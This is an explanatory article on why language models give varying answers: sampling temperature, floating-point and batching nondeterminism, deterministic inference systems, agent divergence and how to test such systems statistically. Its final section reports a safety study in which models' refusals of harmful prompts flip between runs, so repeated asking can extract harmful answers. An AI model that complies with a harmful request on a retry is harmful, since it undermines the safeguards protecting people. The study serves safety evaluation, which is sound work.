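# Learned systems whose answers vary: randomness, harmful associations and reproducibility

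## Why does the same system give different answers to the same question?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. A training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, until these probabilities fit a very large body of existing writing, so developers do not write the rules by hand. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini combine a language model with a good deal of ordinary software, as do programs that write code, search databases and send email for people.

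A learned system that is asked the same question twice is likely to give two different answers. Often the difference is trivial. *The temperature parameter* (2026), a University of New Mexico teaching page, shows a model suggesting an unconventional name for a cat three times at a low-randomness setting. It suggests "Sir Whiskerflame" every time, with small changes to the surrounding text. Variation matters more when the output is a drug dose or a command to delete files. Designers introduce much of the variation in language models deliberately, although it would be a defect in a pocket calculator.

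### From text to probabilities and back to text

The software first cuts the text into tokens, units of a word or part of a word. The model then computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function by the name of softmax turns the logits into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each one and divides by the total, so that every result is positive and they all add up to one. A number called the temperature, T, controls how sharply the high scores stand out. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the formula. In slightly simpler notation, the probability of token i, whose logit is u with the subscript i, is

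$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

Consider a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every logit, so the exponentials become 54.60, 7.39 and 1, and the leading token's probability rises to about 0.87. A temperature of 2 halves every logit, which makes the probabilities more even.

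| Temperature | Token with logit 2 | Token with logit 1 | Token with logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The software now samples one token, meaning it draws the token at random in proportion to these probabilities. It appends the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) describes this loop, which stops when the software draws a special token that marks the end, so the length of an answer also depends on chance.

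Each token a model chooses becomes part of the input for the next choice, so one difference leads to others. A model that draws "Portugal" where an earlier run had "Norway" will go on to write about Portugal. Even if each token had a 99 per cent chance of matching the one in an earlier run, a 200-token answer would match completely only about 13 per cent of the time.

As the temperature falls towards 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. At exactly 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software instead takes the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding. *Effect of Temperature*, a help page from New York University, gives the example of a model completing a sentence about a sunny sky. At a temperature of 0.1 the model will probably produce only "blue", while at 2.0 it may produce "a really peculiar shade of chartreuse".

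Computers usually imitate randomness with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed produces the same sequence of numbers. For example, a sample request in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* sets the seed to 5. A sampled answer will repeat word for word if the seed is fixed and the model's probabilities also stay exactly the same.

### Why designers want randomness at all

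Long before today's learned systems existed, Alan Turing, a British founder of computer science, thought it "probably wise to include a random element in a learning machine". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) argued that randomness can make a search more efficient. Suppose someone wants a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. They can start at 51 and count upwards, or they can try numbers at random. Counting may run into a long block with no solutions, whereas random trial avoids this problem and needs no record of past attempts. Turing saw learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy a teacher. Since a great many behaviours would probably do, the random method seemed better to him.

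Counting works better on Turing's own puzzle. The only answer is 81, which counting reaches on the 31st try, while random guessing would take about 150 tries on average. But his claim was about problems with many solutions, where it is more plausible. It was also about how a machine should learn, so it would be a stretch to read it as advice on how a finished machine should choose its words.

Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes and had it continue the story using different decoding methods. Beam search is related to greedy decoding, but it keeps several candidate continuations and looks for the one with the highest overall probability. It produced the name of a Mexican university over and over. Sampling from the full distribution produced gibberish about Bolivian cattle.

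The researchers found that the probability of a phrase rises each time it recurs, so a method that always picks the likeliest text can get stuck in a loop. People, by contrast, regularly choose words to which a model assigns a fairly low probability. Full sampling fails because tens of thousands of tokens each have a tiny probability but together create a real chance of drawing an absurd one, which then becomes part of the context for everything after it.

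Holtzman and colleagues proposed cutting off this tail with nucleus, or top-p, sampling. The method ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales those probabilities to sum to one. In the toy example at temperature 1, a p of 0.9 keeps the first two tokens, whose probabilities total about 0.91, and drops the third. Rescaling raises the two remaining probabilities to about 0.73 and 0.27. Top-p lets the number of tokens vary from step to step, whereas the older top-k method keeps a fixed number, which is too many when one continuation is obviously right and too few when hundreds would do.

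GPT-2 is a very old model, but looping is still a concern with newer ones. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. This is a manufacturer's advice about its own product, but it agrees with the 2019 experiments.

Some manufacturers have since stopped letting customers control these settings. Starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k value that a developer sends. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, returns an error for any non-default value on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless they have switched off the model's reasoning, which is not possible on GPT-6 Astra, the company's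 most capable released model. Customers therefore cannot choose greedy decoding on these models.

### Variation that nobody chose

Much of the variation comes from deliberate sampling, but switching sampling off would not guarantee identical answers. Anthropic notes in its documentation that even at a temperature of 0.0 "the results will not be fully deterministic". The remaining variation arises because computers round their arithmetic, and the rounding can depend on which other requests the server processes in the same batch.

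The same question can also get a different answer because the system's state has changed. An assistant may have stored a note about the user since last time, or a web search may return a page that did not exist yesterday. The provider may also have changed a default setting or released a new model version. According to Anthropic's *Release Notes*, the company at one point lowered the default top-p for all its models from 0.999 to 0.99 to improve answer quality and reduce errors in tool use. This raised the maximum share of probability that the sampler could discard at each step from 0.1 to 1 per cent, which slightly changed sampling for developers who had never adjusted the setting. A new model version can bring larger changes. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists differences that appear even if customers change only the model's name in their code. For example, requests that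 don't specify how much effort the model should spend now run at medium effort, whereas the previous model ran them at high.

Someone who sees only two different answers cannot tell which of these causes produced them. Turing observed that watching a machine does not normally reveal whether it has a random element, since a machine that based its choices on the digits of pi would look much the same. But the cause matters to a tester. If sampling is the only source of variation, next month's answers will come from the same distribution as today's, so the tester can estimate how often each kind of answer will appear. A change of state can shift the distribution, and the earlier estimates would then no longer apply.

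### Agents, and why an early difference can spread

In this field, an agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The software gives the model a task and a list of actions it may request, such as searching a mailbox or creating a calendar entry. The model produces a request, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or reaches a step limit.

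In ordinary text generation, each word a system produces affects the words that follow. When the system also uses tools, its actions affect the results it gets back, and those results affect what it does next. Suppose the task is to find an email about the budget, look up its sender and arrange a meeting. One run searches for "budget" and another for "budget draft". If the two searches return different emails, the runs may look up different people, and one of them may invite the wrong person even though every step after the search was a sensible response to what came before it.

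An agent can take different actions in different runs of the same question. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested agents built on four models with 200 questions that each required facts from more than one paragraph. The agents could search for titles, retrieve a text or finish with an answer. Across ten runs of each question, the models averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions. With Llama 3.1 70B, the most variable model, runs first diverged at the second step in about half of the tasks, compared with 4 to 6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Mehta attributes many of the failures to an early wrong action that commits the agent to a wrong path.

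Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 office-style tasks, using simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same request, so the environment could not add variation. Sixty per cent of first divergences between runs fell in the first two steps, but those steps made up most of a run, since easy tasks took about two tool calls on average and hard ones about three.

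Agents usually chose the same tools in the same order but gave them different inputs, and fewer than 5 per cent of final answers matched word for word. Variation in the inputs had no significant relation to success, since a search for "alice" finds the same contact as a search for "Alice". However, success was significantly related to how much the choice of tools varied, with 90.2 per cent of runs correct where the sequence of tools was most stable and 61.2 per cent where it was least stable. Some of that gap may exist because harder tasks cause both more variation and more errors. Still, it suggests that an early difference leads to further differences when it changes what the agent learns or does next, and otherwise tends to have little lasting effect.

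Runs are hard to compare step by step because, once their histories differ, the model is responding to a different situation at step five of one run than at step five of the other. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) proposes a measure that compares behaviour given identical histories. The measure adapts an idea from reinforcement learning, the study of learning from rewards, that two situations count as similar if they lead to similar behaviour.

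### Deterministic, reproducible, predictable, robust

People who complain that these systems are "unpredictable" may mean any of several things. A system is *deterministic* if it gives exactly the same output whenever the stated inputs and settings are the same. A result is *reproducible* if someone else can obtain it again, either bit for bit or within a stated statistical margin. A system is *predictable* if a user or tester can say beforehand how it will behave, including on inputs nobody has tried. It is *robust* if it still behaves acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change in ways that should not matter. Yagubyan distinguishes repeating an identical request, which tests consistency, from changing the request, which tests something else. A translation program that always translates a given sentence the same way, but garbles it when the user adds a stray space, is deterministic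 but not robust.

Even manufacturers use these words loosely. Google has withdrawn the temperature setting and advises developers who want to "improve determinism" to write explicit rules into the model's instructions. Such rules may well narrow the range of answers, but they do not make the output identical from run to run, so they improve something closer to predictability than determinism.

A deterministic system can be unpredictable. Turing described a small program on the Manchester computer that, given one sixteen-figure number, replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to a number they had not yet tried. Greedy decoding is similar in that the rule for choosing each token is simple, but the practical way to find out how the model will answer a new question is to ask it. Turing expected that the teacher of a learning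 machine would often be largely ignorant of what went on inside it, but might still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

Even when a system's individual answers are random, its total score over many questions can be predicted well. In a passage on telepathy, Turing imagined a machine that guesses the suits of 400 playing cards at random and perhaps gets 104 right. Nobody could predict which cards it would get right, but with four suits the expected score is 100, and in about 95 sessions out of 100 the machine would score between 83 and 117.

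## Why do answers still vary when sampling is switched off?

A model with fixed weights can give different answers to the same prompt even under greedy decoding (temperature 0), which involves no random choice and so should produce only one answer. For Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Horace He and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

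All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, ending with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and the other 8 with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City. The 992 must have diverged from one another later, because the most common text had only 78 copies.

Answers still vary because the rounded result of a sum depends on the order of addition, which changes with the number of requests a server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in the sum can change the answer.

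### Rounding makes the order of addition matter

Computers hold most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which works like scientific notation with a limited number of digits. With three digits, for example, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250, because there is no room for the last digits of 1,253.4. Every addition may round in this way, so it matters which numbers the computer adds first. Thinking Machines Lab gives an extreme case:

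$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

On the left, adding 0.1 to a number with 21 digits changes nothing, because the 0.1 falls far beyond the last digit the format can hold. Subtracting the large number then leaves 0. On the right, the two large numbers cancel first, so the result is 0.1.

Ordinary numbers can cause the same trouble when the format is coarse. Language models commonly calculate in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps 7 binary digits after the leading digit. The 32-bit format FP32 keeps 23, so its rounding steps are about 65,000 times finer. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half that gap,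 so adding 1 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds them to 1 one at a time, each is less than half the gap, so the total rounds back to 1 both times. In FP32 both orders give the same result.

### Why the order changes from run to run

Language models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with many cores that calculate at the same time. Thinking Machines Lab argues that a common explanation for the variation is mostly wrong. According to that explanation, answers vary because the cores finish in an unpredictable order and the software adds up their results as they arrive. The lab quotes the version given by Yuan and colleagues.

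As a counter-example, He multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU. Every result was identical to the last bit, even though the GPU was using many cores and floating-point numbers. The order in which the cores finish affects the result only if a program uses an "atomic add", an instruction that lets many cores add to one total in whatever order they finish. Programmers can usually avoid it. If there are hundreds of rows of numbers to sum, they can give each row to a single core, or split a row between cores and combine the partial sums in a fixed order. According to Thinking Machines Lab, a language model's computation from text to logits normally contains no atomic adds, and Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) agree in *LLM-42*.

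A server that received the same set of requests twice would therefore produce the same answers twice, but a customer controls only one of those requests. Servers process many requests together in a batch because this is much more efficient, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The small GPU programs that carry out each operation, called kernels, work differently on batches of different sizes.

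Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORUN*, illustrate this with a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d, and a GPU with two processors. If the row is alone in its batch, the kernel splits it to keep both processors busy. One computes a + b, the other computes c + d, and the kernel adds the two results. If the batch has four rows, the kernel can keep both processors busy with whole rows, so a single processor adds a, b, c and d from left to right. The three other rows can therefore change the sum slightly, although none of their numbers are added to it.

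A kernel is batch-invariant if a request's result does not depend on how many other requests the kernel computes with it. Most standard kernels are not batch-invariant, so whether the system is deterministic depends on what counts as the input. For the company that runs the server, the input is the whole batch, and the same batch always gives the same results. A customer who repeats a request can get a different result because the other requests in the batch, which the customer cannot see, change from moment to moment. Fixing the seed does not help, since no random numbers are involved. Using a different kind of chip does not help either, because ordinary processors also add numbers in different orders for different batch sizes.

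### From a rounding error to a different answer

Most rounding differences have no visible effect. For *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four kinds of chip, repeating each test prompt 50 times alongside different prompts. They recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90 per cent of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points over the 50 runs, and only about 1 per cent varied by 5 points or more.

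The large variations occurred where a token's probability was between about 0.1 and 0.9. Rounding changed the logits by similar amounts everywhere, but the softmax function responds most strongly in the middle of its range. If a token has probability p, a small change in its logit changes its probability by about p(1 − p) times as much. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and only 0.01 when p is 0.99. For example, if there are two possible tokens and rounding raises one token's logit by 0.1 relative to the other's, a probability of 50 per cent becomes 52.5 per cent, while a probability of 99 per cent becomes 99.1 per cent.

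Greedy decoding changes its choice only when the top two tokens swap places. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model in one setting gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another setting, "have" came first with 46.65 per cent, against 46.64 per cent for "know". After a swap like this, the model chooses its next token based on different text. Gond and colleagues sent 350 requests to Llama 3.1 8B one at a time and then repeated them in simulated traffic. Typically the two answers matched for hundreds of tokens, but hardly matched after the first mismatch. They were compared position by position, which exaggerates the difference in meaning because one extra word shifts every later word.

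Yuan and colleagues tested whether such changes affect the number of correct answers by running four models with greedy decoding in 12 settings. The settings combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at a time, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across these settings, in percentage points, on two sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
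|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The 9-point variation is the worst case. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so a single answer changes the score by 3.3 points. On MATH500, which is much larger, the same model varied by about 1 point. Even a 1-point difference can reverse a close comparison between two models. The two DeepSeek models, which are reasoning models and write out long workings before they answer, varied more than the other two on both problem sets. This is probably because a longer text contains more near-ties, and an early change can affect more of the text that follows. The length of the DeepSeek models' answers to AIME'24 problems varied by about 9,000 tokens across the settings.

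More precise arithmetic makes swaps rare but not impossible. For the first model in the table, over 90 per cent of MATH500 answers diverged somewhere across the 12 settings in BF16, compared with 2.2 per cent in FP32. FP32 takes roughly twice the memory and twice the running time. Yuan and colleagues propose an alternative called LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each one to 32 bits just before using it. LayerCast needs 34 per cent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 per cent of answers diverged.

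It is less clear which batch sizes cause the most variation. Yuan and colleagues found more with small batches, whereas Fu and colleagues found more with large ones. Yuan's team compared different numbers of GPUs at each batch size, while Fu's team changed the other prompts in the batch on a single GPU, so they were not measuring quite the same thing.

Rounding can also affect answers when sampling is on, because it changes the probabilities from which the software draws. Yuan and colleagues repeated their tests at a temperature of 0.7 in six settings. With 16 runs per AIME'24 problem, the standard deviation of Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy across the settings was 0.71 points in BF16 and zero in FP32. But one of the DeepSeek models, averaged over 64 runs, varied more in FP32 than in BF16, so the benefit of more precise arithmetic is harder to see with sampling on.

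### Fixing the order of addition

Higher-precision arithmetic reduces the rounding differences. He's team instead kept the 16-bit format and added numbers in the same order for every batch size. Only three of the model's operations add up long lists of numbers, so only those needed new kernels.

The easiest operation to make batch-invariant is RMSNorm, which rescales the numbers that represent each token. The new kernel always gives a whole row to one core, even if the batch is so small that other cores sit idle. For matrix multiplication, the team used one configuration for all batch sizes instead of switching to another for small batches. This made it about 20 per cent slower than the standard library. Gond and colleagues measured a much larger loss on their GPU, where the same batch-invariant kernel peaked at 194 trillion operations per second and the standard one reached 527 trillion.

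Attention, which combines information from the earlier tokens, is the hardest operation to make reproducible. There can be many earlier tokens, so kernels normally divide them among several cores, and the number of pieces depends on how many cores are free. A kernel might divide 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 in one batch and two pieces of 500 in another. The new kernel fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number. With a size of 256, 1,000 tokens always make three pieces of 256 and one of 232, so the partial sums are always the same.

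With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the system was slower. On one GPU, an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each with the ordinary software. It took 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel.

The makers of that demonstration had hardly tried to speed it up. Two widely used open-source programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, have since added deterministic modes based on the same idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, a post by SGLang's developers, reports an average slowdown of 34 per cent with SGLang's two faster attention kernels. The developers recommend the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. It also works at temperatures above 0 if each request carries its own seed, so designers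 can make results reproducible and still get the variety they want from sampling.

Thinking Machines Lab also found a use for exact arithmetic in reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a program scores them, and a trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually generate the answers with one piece of software and train with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. In effect, the trainer learns from a slightly different model's answers. In an experiment on mathematics problems, the reward collapsed partway through training when this mismatch was left uncorrected. Either of two remedies prevented the collapse: a standard correction that weights each answer by the ratio of the two probabilities, or making the two pieces of software compute bit-for-bit identical probabilities. The experiment shows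 that rounding differences can disrupt training, but not that training needs exact agreement, since the correction also worked.

### Cheaper ways to get the same answer

With batch-invariant kernels, one customer's request for a deterministic answer can slow down everyone else's requests in the same batch. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together on SGLang and got 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and the speed fell to 415 tokens per second.

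In their alternative, LLM-42, the server generates a few dozen tokens in the ordinary way, then checks them by recomputing them in a single pass. This pass always has the same size, so the order of addition is always the same. It takes little time because the tokens already exist and the GPU can process them all at once. The server releases the tokens that match. At the first mismatch, it keeps the token from the check, discards everything after it and continues from there. It also replaces the intermediate results stored during ordinary generation with those from the check, so that old rounding differences cannot affect later tokens. Every check produces at least one final token, so the process cannot get stuck.

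When one request in 11 was deterministic, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, close to full speed. The main choice is how many tokens to check at a time. Short stretches make poor use of the GPU, but long ones waste more work when a mismatch occurs. Gond and colleagues had to recompute about 7 per cent of tokens when they checked 32 at a time, and 46 per cent when they checked 256. They settled on checking short stretches from several requests together.

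CoRun, a system from Zhao and colleagues, instead keeps the batch size constant by padding every batch with dummy entries to a fixed size, 256 in the experiments. This works because most standard kernels give a request the same result at any position in a batch, as long as the batch size doesn't change. CoRun processes each customer's prompt separately before the answer joins the batch. On three large models it was between 15 and 324 per cent faster than batch-invariant kernels. But the dummy entries waste computation when few requests are active. With only one active request, CoRun became slower than the batch-invariant kernels once the fixed size exceeded 64.

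In CoRun's test of determinism, Zhao and colleagues ran 32 prompts on each model, first alone and then in a batch of 32, and generated at most 8 tokens per prompt. Eight matching tokens would be weak evidence by themselves, because the Feynman answers did not diverge until the 103rd token. But the test also required the probabilities of the chosen tokens to match exactly. This check is much more sensitive because it can detect rounding differences before they change a token.

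The two teams disagree about LLM-42's speed when every request needs a deterministic answer. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on all but one of their workloads, whereas Zhao and colleagues found it slower than both CoRun and batch-invariant kernels. They used different models, and the amount of wasted work seems to vary a good deal between models. In Zhao's tests LLM-42 discarded 18 per cent of its fast tokens on Qwen3-8B and 45 per cent on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that a rounding difference may change which ones. Each team was also testing its own system against a rival's. Zhao and colleagues accept that LLM-42 is the better choice when few requests need determinism or when traffic varies a lot. CoRun suits large jobs,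 such as evaluating a model, in which every request needs determinism and the batch stays full.

### What should count as deterministic?

Besides varying the batch size, a server may process a long prompt in one piece or several, and it may reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same words. In *Vosti* (September 2026), Qin, Du and colleagues argue that deterministic modes have lacked a formal definition that covers all these variations.

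Under their definition, a system is deterministic if any two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state, including the seed, produce logits and tokens that are identical, bit for bit, at every position both answers reach, even if one stops earlier. The model's weights, the number formats, the hardware and the software are fixed, but the requests may arrive at different times, in different traffic and with different results already in storage.

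Qin and colleagues then tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang in four ways. They changed the batch, cut prompts into chunks of different sizes, and reused stored results from an earlier request. They also compared the logits for tokens the model generated one by one with the logits for the same tokens in a prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, both modes passed every test with the FlashAttention 3 attention kernel. vLLM also passed with a kernel written in the Triton programming language, but SGLang's Triton kernel matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between generated and prompt tokens. On Gemma 3 4B, every deterministic mode failed some comparisons in all four tests. The table shows how many matched.

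| System and attention kernel (Gemma 3 4B) | Batch, of 296 | Chunks, of 90 | Writing against reading, of 384 | Reuse, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| SGLang, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |
| Vosti | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

These figures do not mean that customers would often see different answers, because the prompts were random strings of tokens, with lengths chosen to expose problems, and a comparison failed if any bit of any logit differed, even if the most probable token stayed the same. Qin and colleagues say that the mismatches are not necessarily bugs. But engineers cannot assume that a deterministic mode will work equally well for every model. In one case, FlashAttention 3 was choosing its method based partly on the longest text in the batch, so the other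 requests in a batch could still affect a request's result.

Vosti, their own system, comes with a mathematical proof in two parts. The first part covers the software that schedules requests and stores intermediate results. It shows that after every step the server takes, each stored result equals what a fresh computation on the same text would give, so the logits for a request depend only on the text so far. In the second part, which covers the kernels, a checking program compares two uses of the same kernel, for example with a full batch and with a single request, and shows that both perform the same operations in the same order on the request's numbers. To make this possible, Vosti chooses its kernels at startup and never switches between them.

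The proof depends on some things it does not verify, including the compiler that turns the kernels into machine code, the GPU and the link between the two parts. It also assumes that certain intermediate numbers are never infinite or undefined, which Vosti does not check as it runs. The proof applies only to a single GPU and does not cover mixture-of-experts models. It does not guarantee the same answer on different hardware or after a compiler update, so Vosti would not remove all the variation that Yuan and colleagues found across their 12 settings.

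All 5,488 test comparisons across seven models matched, which supports the proof within those limits. Vosti generated tokens 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and slower than either program with determinism switched off. The proof is also large, at about 65,000 lines for a 14,000-line engine.

Even a complete proof of this kind would not show that the answers are right or safe. Qin and colleagues point out that a system that returned zeros for every prompt would satisfy their definition.

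## How much does one test tell us about a system whose answers vary?

Few customers use the deterministic modes described above, so a tester who runs a task once usually sees one of several possible outcomes. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, treat each run as the toss of a weighted coin, in which a given system has a fixed probability of success on a given task that the tester does not know. An agent that succeeds 70 per cent of the time will usually pass a single test, and that pass does not distinguish it from an agent that always succeeds.

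The tester can estimate the probability of success by running the task many times and counting the successes, but a small number of runs gives a very rough estimate. Testers usually express this uncertainty as a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 experiments. If an agent succeeds on 8 runs out of 10, a standard formula (Wilson's) gives an interval from 49 to 94 per cent. With 80 successes out of 100, the interval is 71 to 87 per cent. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many runs.

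### What a clean record can establish

Testers often want to know how bad a system could be if it has never failed in front of them. Suppose it fails with probability p on each run and the runs are independent. The chance of no failures in n runs is then (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To find an upper bound for p, set this chance to 5 per cent and solve:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

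The approximation works because the natural logarithm ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. If the true failure rate were higher than this bound, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5 per cent. Statisticians call this result the rule of three.

| Runs without a failure | Exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | no use |
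| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

One successful run is therefore compatible with a system that fails 19 times out of 20. The bound is a worst case rather than an estimate, so a bound of 3 per cent after 100 clean runs does not mean that the system fails 3 per cent of the time. A single failure raises the bound considerably, for example from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent in 300 runs.

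The rule requires independent runs, which testers have to arrange. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested agents on office work that changes records in a database. They restored the database before every attempt so that one run's changes could not help or hinder the next. If a lightly loaded server using greedy decoding repeats exactly the same computation 300 times, the tester learns almost nothing beyond what one run would show, and a busier server might still give a different answer.

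The test inputs also have to match the inputs the system will receive in use. Three hundred runs of one prompt without a failure put an upper limit on the failure rate for that prompt only. Three hundred prompts drawn at random from customers' real requests, each run once without a failure, put an upper limit on the average failure rate for requests of that kind, as long as customers keep asking for similar things. Neither result covers an attacker who looks for unusual prompts. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

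Even with ideal inputs, it would take about three million runs without a failure to show that a failure rate is below one in a million. Running that many tests is impractical for behaviours too rare to appear in a test set, and aviation requires even lower rates for its worst failures.

### Refusals that change between runs

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and safety tests commonly send each request once to see whether the model refuses. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts from two public collections to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, producing 70,080 answers. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

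Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 per cent of prompts had a decision flip, meaning that their 20 answers did not all get the same label. The table gives the percentage of prompts with a flip among the five answers at each temperature and among all 20.

| Model | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1.0 | All 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
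| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |

The last column is higher partly because 20 answers give a rare response more chances to appear. If a model complies 5 per cent of the time and otherwise refuses, five answers will show a flip about 23 per cent of the time and 20 answers about 64 per cent. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the number of answers.

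Larsen then checked how often the label on a single answer matched the most common of the prompt's 20 labels, which was counted as the right verdict. For Llama 3.1 8B, it matched 92.5 per cent of the time. Using the majority of three answers raised this to 95.1 per cent, and using ten raised it to 97.8 per cent. Larsen also compared single answers with the majority of five answers at the same fixed temperature. They matched 98.7 per cent of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3 per cent at temperature 1.0.

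For safety, though, the majority is a questionable standard. A prompt that gets 14 refusals and 6 harmful answers counts as refused, but a person who wants the harmful answer can ask again. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, the model complied at least once in 20 answers. Larsen calculated that in the median such case, a user would need about two attempts to get a harmful answer.

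Some of the flips came from the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical greedy answers to each of 154 prompts, but the judge labelled them inconsistently for 9 of those prompts. The same thing happened with only 1 of 643 prompts for Llama. Larsen also had a second judge label these two models' answers. Counting only the answers on which both judges agreed reduced the flip rate from 26.8 to 17.5 per cent, although this probably also removed some genuinely borderline answers. Counting partial compliance as refusal reduced the average flip rate across all four models from 24.9 to 11.4 per cent.

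The instability was also concentrated in requests for copyrighted text. Fewer than 16 of the 20 answers agreed for 89 per cent of these 112 prompts, compared with 22 per cent of prompts about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword, so the categories are rough, but the models' answers seem to have varied most where it was least clear whether they should refuse. All four models are also small by current standards. The study gives good reason to distrust a verdict based on one answer, but it is weak evidence about how often a leading model would switch between refusing and complying when asked for help with a weapon.

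### How much an agent's score depends on luck

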